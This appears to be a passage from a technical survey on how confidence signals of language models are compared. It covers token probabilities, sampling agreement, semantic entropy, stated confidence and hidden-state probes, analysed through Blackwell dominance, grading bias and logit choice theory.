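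*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) explains that AUROCs for spotting mistakes aren't comparable across classifiers, because each classifier makes its own mistakes and spotting them is a different task for each. The same goes for one model under two prompts if the prompts lead to different answers.

A user can still compare two whole systems, each with its own answers and signal, but learns little about the signals from the result. Suppose one prompt gets 80% of answers right and has no signal, while another gets 50% right and has signal A from the previous section. The quiz writer earns 0.60 per question by accepting every answer from the first prompt and 0.20 by using A with the second, because the first prompt's answers are better.

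### How comparisons end up with different answers

Asking a model for its confidence can change its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gave five models the same questions under two prompts. One prompt asked for a short guess and a probability, and the other asked only for a short guess. The two answers differed on 59.5% of questions. Some differed only in wording, but each wording still has its own token score.

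Majority voting can change which answer is being scored. In the presidents example, the proposed answer in the prompt was Monroe, which is wrong, but a vote over the five samples returns Jefferson, the right answer. The agreement share of 0.40 then applies to Jefferson, while P(True) applies to Monroe. A fair comparison would use Monroe's share, 0.20.

The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence doesn't measure the quality of the confidence scores either. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one right response scores 2. The scores rank the right response above all the wrong ones, yet the wrong answer wins the vote 4 to 2, and it would still win if the five scores were shuffled among the responses in any way.

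A third way to break the rule is to take the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer. Kim and Kang tested how much this matters. Under the prompt that had produced the model's answers, the mean token score dropped from 0.732 to 0.273, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer's score averaged 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. Computing this score requires knowing the right answer, so users couldn't use it as a confidence signal.

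Published comparisons don't always give enough detail to check for these problems. Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve studies. Three of the fifteen descriptions omitted which answer the researchers scored, and four omitted which prompt they used when reading the signal. Of the other eleven methods, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did.

### One answer, many token scores

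For their main experiment, Kim and Kang generated each answer once and held it fixed. They used five open models trained to follow instructions, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Ministral families. The questions came from four datasets, TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Pairing each model with each dataset gave 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers each. They prompted the models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. A program marked a guess as correct if it matched an accepted answer, or if one contained the other.

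The researchers then kept the guess, the stated probability and the label fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when they measured its token score (its length-normalised probability).

| Prompt | Reply opens with | Mean token score | Token-score AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, then "Answer:" | the guess | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Bare question | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Bare question | "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
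| Request for a short guess only | "Guess:" | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt, which produced the guess | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The researchers collected stated confidence only once, so its mean AUROC is 0.702 in every comparison. This is higher than the AUROC of the token score read after a bare question, but lower than that of the token score read after the full confidence prompt.

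From the first row to the last, the token score's AUROC rose in all 20 settings. In 8 of them, the better signal changed from stated confidence to the token score, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie in both rows. The better signal also changed in 5 other settings, but the intervals were too wide to confirm it.

A change of scale can't raise AUROC, so the new text must have changed how the confidence readings rank the answers. The rise is evidence against the first reading dominating the last, but it doesn't prove that the last dominates the first.

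The better signal also flipped in 8 settings under ECE, which depends on the level of the scores. The mean token score was below the share of right answers in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the confidence prompt. Recalibration can correct the level, but only for the prompt on which it was fitted. Applying it to scores read under the other prompt raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, from a base between 0.17 and 0.20.

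Most of the rise in AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short guess. It added 0.109 in the table, while the request for a probability added nothing. These contributions depend on the order of the edits. With "Answer:" kept as the opening, the same instruction raised AUROC by 0.173 and the request for a probability lowered it by 0.033.

A likely reason is that a model given a bare question may be about to write a full sentence, so the token score of a plain "Thomas Jefferson" would mostly reflect uncertainty about wording. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When the answers were single letters and every prompt asked for a letter, the AUROC gap between the two signals changed by only 0.043 on average, and the ranking of the two signals never changed.

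A prompt may also favour the answers it produced. Kim and Kang found this effect by comparing each model's guess under the confidence prompt with the answer it gave when asked only for a short guess. The two had nearly the same token score after a bare question, but under the confidence prompt, the guess produced by that prompt scored 0.187 higher. This effect can't explain most of the rise in AUROC, because AUROC for the short-guess answers also rose, from 0.573 after a bare question to 0.730 under the confidence prompt, which hadn't produced them. AUROC for these answers was highest, at 0.775, under the short-guess prompt.

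The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, where AUROC rose in all 16 settings. In base models, which haven't had the instruction training, AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. These models often didn't follow the requested format, and one gave usable output for only 12% of questions.

"The token score" is therefore a family of signals, one for each protocol. A protocol specifies the whole prompt, where the answer starts and how token probabilities are combined. Kim and Kang built six protocols from three contexts and two ways of combining the probabilities. In 17 of the 20 settings, the token score had the higher AUROC under some of the six protocols and stated confidence had the higher AUROC under others, so a ranking of the two signals holds only for a specified protocol. For scoring a model's own answer, the sensible choice is the prompt that produced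 the answer, because the user will read the score in that context.

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Xia and colleagues asked models to rate the same answer under seven prompts that differed in the response scale or the key word. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

An answer's spelling also affects the confidence it gets. When Kim and Kang had models rate correct TriviaQA answers, using the dataset's main form instead of the first listed alternative raised confidence by 0.152 on average where the two differed. A right answer got only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. Answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 0.18, so the models did take some account of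 the answer.

If stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers to the same question, much of its AUROC of 0.702 probably comes from differences between questions.

### A new mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Changing the share of right answers doesn't by itself affect dominance, but a new set of questions usually also changes each signal's rates on right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones. One signal is "high" on every easy question and "low" on every hard one, whether or not the answer is right. A second signal is "high" for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike. Because each signal has only two values, the ranges of their posteriors determine which one dominates.

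| Share of easy questions | Posteriors, difficulty signal | Posteriors, answer signal | Dominant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.80 | difficulty |
| 80% | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.42 and 0.92 | neither |
| 100% | 0.90 only | 0.69 and 0.97 | answer |

Each signal works the same way in all three rows. But the difficulty signal is "high" for 10% of wrong answers in the first row, 31% in the second and all of them in the third.

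Real token scores behave partly like the difficulty signal. Zhou and colleagues collected over 660,000 responses from five open models to maths and science questions. One of their scores is the gap between the logits of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the whole response. A right response scored higher than a wrong response to a different question 80% of the time, but higher than a wrong response to the same question only 58% of the time. For one model, Gemma 4-26B, the same-question figure was 50%, or chance. The AUROC over all responses was also 0.80, because nearly all pairs of responses come from different questions.

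The mix of errors also matters, especially for sampling dispersion. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sampled three answers to each question and divided the questions where all three were wrong into those where a wrong answer repeated and those where the wrong answers scattered. With the model LLaDA on TriviaQA, disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.963 for detecting scattered errors and 0.506 for repeated ones.

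Some of that difference arises because agreement also defines the two groups. With two other measures of how much the full responses varied, the gap was smaller but still between 0.08 and 0.29 across four models and three datasets.

Repeated errors made up 77% of LLaDA's errors on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.506 for repeated errors and 0.963 for scattered ones, so the overall AUROC was 0.77 × 0.506 + 0.23 × 0.963 = 0.61. For another model, Dream, repeated errors made up 30% of errors on the same dataset. With that share, LLaDA's overall AUROC would have been 0.82. Using the same questions for both models doesn't remove this problem. Of the 347 questions that both got wrong, 181 had repeated errors from LLaDA and scattered ones from Dream, and only 17 had the opposite pattern.

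### When the grading favours one signal

To grade thousands of answers, researchers usually use a program that measures how closely each answer matches a reference, or another language model. Both methods make mistakes, and how much these distort the comparison depends on whether they are related to the confidence signals.

If the grader flips each label at random with probability p, and half the answers are right, the measured AUROC follows a formula that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive:

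measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the order of the signals stays the same. Dominance is also preserved, because among the answers labelled right, each signal's rates are a weighted average of its true rates on right and wrong answers, with the same weights for both signals. A garbling table that works for the true labels therefore works for the noisy ones, and the reverse also holds unless the labels are pure noise.

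Grading mistakes that are related to a signal are much worse. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each are long. A score that is high for short answers and low for long ones carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks every long right answer as wrong. The 50 answers labelled right are all short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long, so the measured AUROC rises to 0.83.

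Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this bias in common benchmarks. ROUGE-L (F1), a popular measure of word overlap, favours short answers, as sequence probability does. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of eight uncertainty methods. Answer length alone did well under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models graded the answers. The language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-graded answers. But if the same model supplies both the signal and the grade, its mistakes may again favour the signal.

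The choice of grader also makes cherry-picking possible. When Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader that gave each method its best results, the share of tests in which semantic entropy ranked among the top three rose from 12.5% to 33%. For the lowest token log-probability in the answer, it rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend averaging the AUROC over several graders. Averaging over four roughly halves its standard deviation.

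In Kim and Kang's experiment, requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.39 on the three datasets where they could use this stricter grading rule. The AUROC gap between the signals changed by only about 0.03, much less than when the prompt changed.

### What to record before comparing

- the questions, where they came from, and the share the model got right
- the model, prompt and decoding settings that produced each answer, and the exact text of the answer
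- for a token score, the full prompt under which it was read, where the answer starts, and how the token probabilities were combined
- for sampling dispersion, the number of samples, the temperature and the grouping rule
- for stated confidence, the wording and scale of the request, and whether the model rated its own answer or a supplied one
- the grading rule, and how often it agrees with people on a sample of the same answers

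## Rankings that follow from how the signals are produced

Once the answers and their grading are fixed, we can rank some signals without data. A signal dominates any garbling of it, so if we know how to produce one signal from another, we can rank the two for every model and every set of questions.

### Samples and the distribution behind them

If the editor knew the exact probability of every answer the model might give to a question, the editor could draw five answers at random using those probabilities. The result would be statistically the same as asking the model five times with the same prompt and temperature. The full distribution therefore dominates any number of samples and anything computed from them, such as agreement share or semantic entropy.

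Sampling can lose a lot of information. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the model gives each answer either 80% or 40% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. The higher rate applies to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A user with a threshold of 0.7 gains 1 from accepting a right answer and loses 7/3 from accepting a wrong one.

| What the user sees | Expected payoff |
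|---|---|
| Up to 3 new samples | 0 |
| 5 new samples | 0.009 |
| 10 new samples | 0.025 |
| The exact probability | 0.050 |

Even if three new samples all agree with the answer, it has only a 0.68 probability of being right, so the user rejects it.

Agreement over k + 1 samples dominates agreement over k. Suppose m of k + 1 new samples agree with the answer, and the user discards one at random. With probability m/(k + 1), the discarded sample agreed and the count drops to m − 1. Otherwise the count stays at m. Because the samples are independent draws, the remaining count has the same distribution as a count over k samples, and the user can discard a sample without knowing whether the answer is correct.

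If the answer is one of the samples, the user has to keep it and discard one of the others. Jefferson appeared twice in five samples, so discarding one of the other four at random leaves Jefferson in 1 of 4 samples a quarter of the time and in 2 of 4 the rest of the time. The argument also assumes that the answer stays the same, but if an editor takes the majority answer, a sixth sample may change it.

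Entropy has no such guarantee. With up to seven samples, each value of discrete semantic entropy corresponds to only one set of group sizes, so the same argument works. At eight samples it breaks down. Four groups of two have an entropy of 2 bits, and so do one group of four and four single answers:

4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.125 × 3 = 2

This can make an extra sample harmful. Suppose right answers come from questions where the model gives one answer half the time and otherwise gives a stray answer that it never repeats. Suppose wrong answers come from questions where it chooses evenly among four answers. Four answers can form at most four groups, so five or more groups mean that the answer is right.

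With seven samples, a user can identify 50% of right answers with certainty from the entropy. With eight, 64% of right answers produce five or more groups, but the most common pattern is a group of four with four single answers, which has the same entropy as four groups of two. The user can therefore identify only 36% of right answers with certainty. A user who can't tolerate any errors does better with the entropy of seven samples than with the entropy of eight.

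Agreement share and entropy can't be ranked against each other either. In the presidents example, Jefferson and Monroe had the same entropy but different shares, and regrouping the other samples changed the entropy without changing Jefferson's share. The full list of groups, with the answer's own group marked, dominates both.

### The confidence number and the numbers not written

Before a model writes "85%", it computes a probability for every number it could write there. *ConfTuner* (2025) recovers this distribution, q, by applying the softmax to only the logits of the numbers from 0 to 100, as one can with option letters. The written number is either a random draw from q or its most probable value, so q dominates it. For example, a model can write "85%" for two answers when q puts 0.9 on 85 for one and is split between 85 and 30 for the other. How much a user gains from seeing q instead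 of the written number has to be measured.

A fine score also dominates its own rounded version. But asking the model for a coarser rating produces a new signal, not a rounded version of the old one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports on five Qwen2.5 models that were asked for confidence in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlation between the numbers and the labels was only 0.13.

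In the third format, a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so passing makes sense only if the answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. Of 15,000 stated numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions. The coarser formats were therefore not rounded versions of the number, and the way they were produced doesn't rule out their being more informative.

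### One wording and its meaning

Sequence probability covers only one wording of an answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a limited amount of probability. The probability of a meaning is the sum over all its wordings:

P(meaning | x) = Σ P(s | x)

A meaning's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, and neither the sum nor any single term determines the other. For example, a wording with a probability of 0.3 could belong to a meaning with a probability of 0.3 or 0.95. How the signals are produced therefore doesn't rank sequence probability against the probability of the meaning, which agreement share estimates. The distribution over all strings dominates both probabilities.

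The probability of an answer's meaning would Blackwell-dominate the probability of its exact wording if how a meaning's probability is divided among its wordings were unrelated to correctness. The wording's probability would then be the meaning's probability multiplied by an irrelevant random number. That seems a reasonable approximation for many short answers. But if a model tends to use a stock phrase for facts that appeared often in its training data, the wording is itself evidence of correctness.

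When the model chooses from a list of options, this competition can't change the winner if the total probability of all unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and the unlisted strings total 0.25, the winner stays the same. The competition can still distort the winner's confidence score, because the winning meaning could have a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75.

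### One chain of reasoning and many

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, write the probability of an answer a to a question x as a sum over every chain r that the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ P(a | r, x) P(r | x)

There are far too many chains to add up. Resampling whole responses estimates the sum, while a token score read after one chain gives only P(a | r, x) for that chain. Suppose the model can reason about the third president in three ways:

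| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of "Jefferson" after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.594 + 0.006 + 0.05 = 0.65. An editor who gets "Jefferson" after the first chain sees a token score of 0.99, and one who gets it after the third sees 0.50. Resampling gives both about 0.65.

The first score is so high because the chain has usually reached its conclusion by the time it gives the answer, which only repeats that conclusion. Li, Qiang and colleagues identify this as a source of overconfidence. The average also loses information, because it doesn't show that the third chain ended in doubt. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the uncertainty of the question from the uncertainty of the question together with one line of reasoning. Neither can be computed from the other.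 A user who keeps several complete responses with their token scores has a signal that dominates the agreement share over those responses.

### Stated confidence and the answer's tokens

If stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the answer's token probabilities, those probabilities would dominate it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 30 models and similarly describes stated confidence as a lossy channel. On individual answers, stated confidence was only weakly associated with the confidence computed from logits. But either a noisy copy or a signal with a separate source could produce this weak association.

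Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Each layer of the model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every token. The researchers replaced the hidden state just after a high-confidence answer with the one from the same position after a low-confidence answer. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Intervening just before the answer, at the position where the model computes the first answer token's probabilities, had no such effect.

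Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. So stated confidence in this model isn't simply a readout of the answer's token probabilities, and how the two signals are produced doesn't determine which is more informative.

This doesn't prove that stated confidence adds any information about correctness, because the rest of its variance could be unrelated to whether the answer is right. In the same model, the AUROC was 0.75 for the length-normalised token score and 0.71 for stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 between the two signals in four models. Each signal helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, but a signal can do that without helping to predict which answers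 are right.

### What a signal contains and what a method extracts

Token probabilities, samples and stated confidence all come from the model's hidden states. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the hidden states could reproduce any of the three, with random draws where needed. The hidden states and the prompt together are therefore at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as any signal computed from them.

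A model's internal state doesn't dominate signals that use a second model, because the second model's weights contain information from its own training that the first model's internal state may lack. In *Probability is Not Enough*, one such signal counts the tokens where two models' next-token distributions strongly disagree.

Blackwell's ranking assumes a user who can carry out any computation, which limits its usefulness even for the signals it covers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages that contain the enemy's plans. A reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the messages more useful to that reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about processing data before training a model on it. A user with limited computing power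 can therefore do better with a garbling of a signal than with the original.

A linear probe is the usual tool for extracting information from hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights fitted on labelled examples, and turns the sum into a probability. Probes often do better than stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best layer's probe did so in all three domains tested. But a simple token score can beat a probe. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), the probe's AUROC on code written by Qwen2.5-Coder was 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the same code.

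The gap can be much larger when the questions change. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and scored each on how well it picked out unreliable answers, from 0 for chance to 1 for the best possible. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training questions resembled the test questions, compared with 0.57 for sequence probability, which needs no training. When trained on a single dataset from a different task, the probe scored only 0.32. New probes trained on the test distribution still worked, so the hidden states still contained the information, but the old weights no longer extracted it.

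Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement across ten samples, a probe, and stated confidence on the same 842 questions. They measured resolution, which is roughly the variance of a score after recalibration. Agreement had the highest resolution at 0.064, followed by the probe at 0.052 and stated confidence at 0.032. The probe was trained to predict, from one hidden state at the end of the prompt, whether the samples would disagree. Agreement is computed from the samples themselves, so it does not rely on that prediction.

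### The "Knowing-Saying Gap" experiment

A probe also extracts only the information that helps predict its training labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses two- to four-step arithmetic problems in which one of the earlier answers in the conversation has been replaced with a wrong one. The full dataset has 500 problems and 1,400 versions of them, with five types of error, such as adding instead of multiplying or being off by one. The paper tests four small models from the Qwen and Llama families, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

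The probe was trained to tell corrupted conversations from clean ones. It was also tested on whether it could predict failure, using only the corrupted conversations. A conversation counted as a failure if the model's final answer was wrong but had been right in the clean version.

| Model | Probe, detecting corruption | Probe, predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
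| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe detected corruption almost perfectly but predicted failure no better than chance. A score based on the average gap between the two most probable tokens predicted failure better in the Llama models, with AUROCs of 0.585 for the smaller model and 0.621 for the larger. When the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence on a numerical scale, the models used only two values, and answers at both were wrong about equally often.

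Goel and colleagues conclude that the models encode the corruption but don't express it. The result is limited evidence for ranking signals of correctness, because the near-chance figures don't show that the hidden states lack information about the outcomes. If a probe labels nearly every corrupted conversation "corrupted", its output hardly varies within that group and can't separate one outcome from another. A probe trained on the outcomes themselves might have done better.

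The failure label also differs from correctness. A problem the model got wrong in both versions counts as a non-failure. The models got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right, so most non-failures were probably wrong answers too.

The average log-probability of the tokens is also easy to misjudge. As a measure of uncertainty, it had AUROCs of 0.417 and 0.411 for predicting failure in the Llama models, which the paper calls mildly anti-predictive. A Bayesian who had learned this from earlier data would reverse the score and get AUROCs of 0.583 and 0.589, close to those of the token-gap score. But there were so few failures that all of these differences could be noise.

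### Moving sampling information into stated confidence

Reasoning can make stated confidence much more informative without changing the model's weights. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, 270 questions. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the reasoning off or adding the word "Wait" to keep it going. They compared the model's stated confidence with semantic entropy over ten answers given without reasoning.

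| Signal | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

With longer reasoning, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.851 at about 3,400 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, given only the reasoning, produced an uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.841. Podolak and Verma infer that the model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it wrote down while reasoning, and that the model has no hidden confidence estimate to draw on.

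The second half of that explanation fits the data well, but the first half goes too far. Without reasoning, the model may have stated its confidence poorly only because it failed to express information in its hidden states, and Kumaran and colleagues found such information in other models. The two scores from the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so their similar AUROCs don't show that they carried the same information.

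The table also does not rank stated confidence against semantic entropy, because stated confidence applies to the model's final answer and semantic entropy applies to the most common answer among the ten samples. The accuracy column shows how different those answers were.

Training can have a similar effect with the answers held fixed. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured their spread as an entropy. They used graded answers to convert this entropy into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. At test time the model needs only the question and one answer. On factual questions, the AUROC of its stated uncertainty rose from 0.519 to 0.815, and its ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.07.

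The two signals would be equivalent if the model had learned to state the entropy exactly, and the entropy would dominate if the model's errors in stating it were unrelated to correctness. The rank correlation between the signals was 0.67, so the model was far from stating the entropy exactly, but these errors may be related to correctness. A version of the model rewarded directly for matching the correctness labels had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.834, and a lower correlation with the entropy, 0.52. This suggests that stated uncertainty can contain information that the entropy does not, in which case neither signal would be a garbling of the other.

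Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its ten samples were right. The planned version used only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the training targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. An unplanned second version included the other questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774.

Cacioli compares this with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and concludes that about a quarter of their information was lost. But that AUROC was computed from the number of correct samples, which no user could observe without the answer key. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the stated confidence before and after training applies to different answers.

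The retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The pub quiz writer, with a threshold of 0.5, could use this signal to decide which answers to keep, but the museum editor, with a threshold of 0.8, would still have to check every answer.

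## What logit choice models say about probability, spread and confidence

Even if we know how a model produces its confidence signals, we can't rank many pairs of them, including token probabilities and stated confidence. We might be able to rank more pairs if we also assume how choices depend on the value of the options. The standard assumption in economics is logit choice, and language models pick their tokens by the same formula. Some of the results economists have proved about random choice and confidence therefore apply to language models, but fewer than one might expect from the shared formula.

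### One formula with four derivations

Under logit choice, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(V(i)/τ) / Σ exp(V(j)/τ)

where V(i) is the option's value and τ measures noise. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = (V(A) − V(B))/τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that the ratio of two options' probabilities must not depend on what else is on offer (*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, 2026). If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu must leave that ratio at two to one.

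People often violate this axiom. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The commuter would presumably still drive half the time, but the axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely, so each option gets a probability of one third. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces this objection to a 1960 review of Luce by the economist Gérard Debreu.

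Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in 1974 by assuming that people always take the best option but that an observer sees only part of each option's value. The full value of option i is V(i) + τε(i), where ε(i) is a random draw from an extreme-value distribution and can represent what the observer doesn't know. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives the two-option formula. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the general case. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits the formula to a language model's choices at temperature zero, where the noise term represents differences between dilemmas, not between repeated answers to the same dilemma.

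In their 1995 theory of quantal response, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey treated the noise as mistakes. They wrote λ for 1/τ, so a chooser with λ = 0 picks at random and one with a very large λ nearly always picks the best option. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the other players' mistakes, so in equilibrium each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to everyone else's. According to *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), laboratory estimates of λ for people range from 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Given two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1, a person picks the better one 60% of the time if λ = 4 and 83% of the time if λ = 16.

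Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay gave a fourth derivation in 2015, called rational inattention. Their chooser doesn't know the values and can learn about them at a cost proportional to mutual information. The best plan leads to

P(i | values) = P₀(i) exp(V(i)/c) / Σ P₀(j) exp(V(j)/c)

where c is the price of information and P₀(i) is how often the chooser picks option i across all situations. If the options look alike in advance, the P₀ terms cancel and leave the logit formula. In this derivation choices are random because the chooser has limited information, so each choice is itself a signal about the values. The other three derivations don't require the noise to have anything to do with what the chooser knows.

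### The same formula in a language model

Softmax decoding is the logit formula with logits in place of values and the sampling temperature T in place of τ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling a token is equivalent to adding extreme-value noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) matches λ with 1/T, assuming that a model's logits are proportional to expected payoffs.

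The formula does not support that assumption. Any list of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms, so those logarithms can serve as logits. A program that names presidents at random, favouring short surnames, therefore has logits too, but they reflect no belief about who the third president was. The formula becomes a testable claim only when someone compares the logits with separately measured payoffs, or checks whether they stay the same when the prompt changes.

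### Randomness, confidence and payoff

If a language model were a Bayesian chooser, we might expect better information to make its choices steadier and its confidence higher. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, the economists Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues work out when this is true. In their model, a chooser sees a signal about two options, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the one with the higher expected value. They rank signals by how random the resulting choices are, by the chooser's average confidence in having picked the better option, and by expected payoff. One signal's choices count as less random than another's if, in every state of the world, the more common choice is at least as common under the first signal as under the second.

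Within one logit family, the three rankings agree. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and the signal points to each option with its logit probability. The signal is right 73% of the time when the noise τ is 1 and 88% when τ is 0.5. The chooser follows the signal, so each percentage is also the frequency of the more common choice, the average confidence and the expected payoff. Chambers and colleagues prove that lowering the noise improves all three throughout such a family.

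Outside a logit family, better information can sharply lower confidence. In one of their examples, one option is worth 1, while the other is worth 0 with probability 98% and 100 with probability 2%. Someone who can't tell them apart picks either, expects 1.5 and is 50% confident of having the better one. Someone who learns which is which chooses the gamble and expects 2, but is only 2% confident of having the better one.

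Confidence and consistency can also both rise while the expected payoff falls. Suppose the better option is worth 10 in half of all cases and 1 in the rest, and the worse option is always worth nothing. One signal leads to the better option 49.5% of the time when 10 is at stake and 90% of the time when 1 is at stake. Replacing it with a signal whose rates are 48% and 95% makes choices less random and raises average confidence from 0.70 to 0.715. But the expected payoff drops from 2.925 to 2.875, because the extra mistakes happen when the stakes are high.

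More data can also make choices more random. The paper shows this with an abstract signal whose rates are 0.9 and 0.2, and the same rates can describe a check on a model's answers. Suppose half the answers are right, and a check reads "high" for 90% of right answers and "low" for 20% of wrong ones. A user earns 1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The user accepts when a single check reads "high", but with two independent checks accepts only if both do.

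| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Confidence after accepting | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Average confidence after rejecting | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| Expected payoff | 0.55 | 0.585 |

Two checks are at least as informative as one, because the user can always ignore the second. Yet adding the second check can make the user's choices look more random. The frequency of accepting drops from 0.90 to 0.81 for right answers and from 0.80 to 0.64 for wrong ones, so both move closer to an even split between accepting and rejecting. With one check, the user accepts most wrong answers, and the second check corrects some of those mistakes.

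Confidence is a better guide when the payoff depends only on whether the choice is correct, as in this example. A Bayesian's average confidence then equals the expected payoff, because choices with an average posterior of 0.585 are right 58.5% of the time. When the stakes vary, one can instead measure how much utility the chooser would demand to switch options. On average, this is twice the gain over choosing blindly. In the gamble example, the informed chooser would demand 1 to switch, and the gain is 0.5.

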